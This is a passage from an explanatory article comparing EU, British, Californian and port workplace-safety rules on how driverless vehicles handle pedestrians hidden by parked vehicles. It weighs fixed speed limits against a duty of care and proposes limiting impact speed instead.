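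The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, are the most explicit of the four. They call for "anticipatory behaviour" when a critical situation could become imminent, and give "unobstructed and obstructed vulnerable road users" as an example. A manufacturer therefore cannot argue that a hidden pedestrian was outside the rules. But the regulation does not specify how much anticipation is enough, so assessors might disagree about whether a car that slows from 50 to 45 km/h beside a row of vans complies.

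Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not mention hidden pedestrians, but the Highway Code, the official guide for British road users, helps to show how such a driver behaves. It tells drivers to go carefully and slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans, because children may run out. A developer would therefore find it hard to defend a car that never slows down for these vans, even if it reacts very quickly.

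California requires manufacturers to certify that their driverless cars are designed to obey its traffic law. That law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent having due regard for weather, visibility" and other conditions. A car can break this rule while staying below the posted limit, so the Waymo in Santa Monica could have been going too fast even below the 25 mph limit. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. An officer may find it easy to issue one for running a red light, but would struggle to justify one for passing a queue at 17 mph when nobody has stepped out.

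California also sets a speed limit for one kind of blind spot. The limit is 15 mph (24 km/h) at an intersection without signals, stop signs or yield signs if the driver cannot see 100 feet (30 m) along the crossing roads during the last 100 feet of the approach. Legislators wrote this rule for cross traffic, and it does not apply to a gap between parked cars, but it shows that a law can define a blocked view by distance and set a speed limit for it.

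### Inside a port

Much of this law does not apply inside ports. American vehicle standards cover vehicles built "primarily for use on public streets, roads, and highways", according to the statute quoted by NHTSA. This excludes tractors designed only to move containers around a terminal, and heavy road trucks exceed the weight limit for FMVSS 127. In Britain, the offence of dangerous driving covers roads and other public places, so it may apply on a port road that the public can use, but not in a closed container yard.

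Workplace safety law fills most of the gap and puts the duty on the employer. British employers must protect workers and visitors "so far as is reasonably practicable", and must organise a workplace so that pedestrians and vehicles can move safely. An inspector can act on a dangerous layout before anyone is hurt. An operator of driverless trucks would therefore have to justify its routes, stacks and speeds together.

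At American marine terminals, OSHA requires stop signs at blind intersections unless the operator provides traffic control, warning mirrors or something equally safe. The rule was written when every vehicle had a driver who could read a sign. For a driverless truck, the operator would have to add the stop to the truck's map and update the map whenever a new container stack creates another blind corner.

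In the EU, vehicles built only for use in a terminal generally count as machinery. A new machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines.

### A number or a duty of care?

With a numerical rule, developers know in advance what to build, and inspectors can check compliance from the vehicle's records without waiting for a crash. Every company has to meet the same limit, so none gains by driving faster past blind spots than its competitors. A general duty lacks these advantages, and courts and regulators usually apply it after someone is hurt, when the same software may already have driven past millions of parked vans.

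But a single speed limit would suit most streets poorly. The strict limit calculated earlier more than triples when the clearance grows from 1 m to 2 m, so a fixed limit of 20 km/h beside parked vehicles would be too fast on a narrow street and needlessly slow on a wide one. Developers might also treat the limit as permission to drive at that speed outside a school. Unlike a fixed limit, a duty of care can take account of the school, the time of day and a nearby ice cream van.

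Regulators could avoid much of this problem by limiting impact speed instead of driving speed. They could set the highest acceptable impact speed for a child who steps out at the worst moment, and specify how fast the child is assumed to walk or run. A car with more clearance or better brakes could then drive faster, and an inspector could still check compliance from recorded data. The general duty would still apply where the permitted driving speed is careless, such as just after a ball rolls out from between two parked cars.
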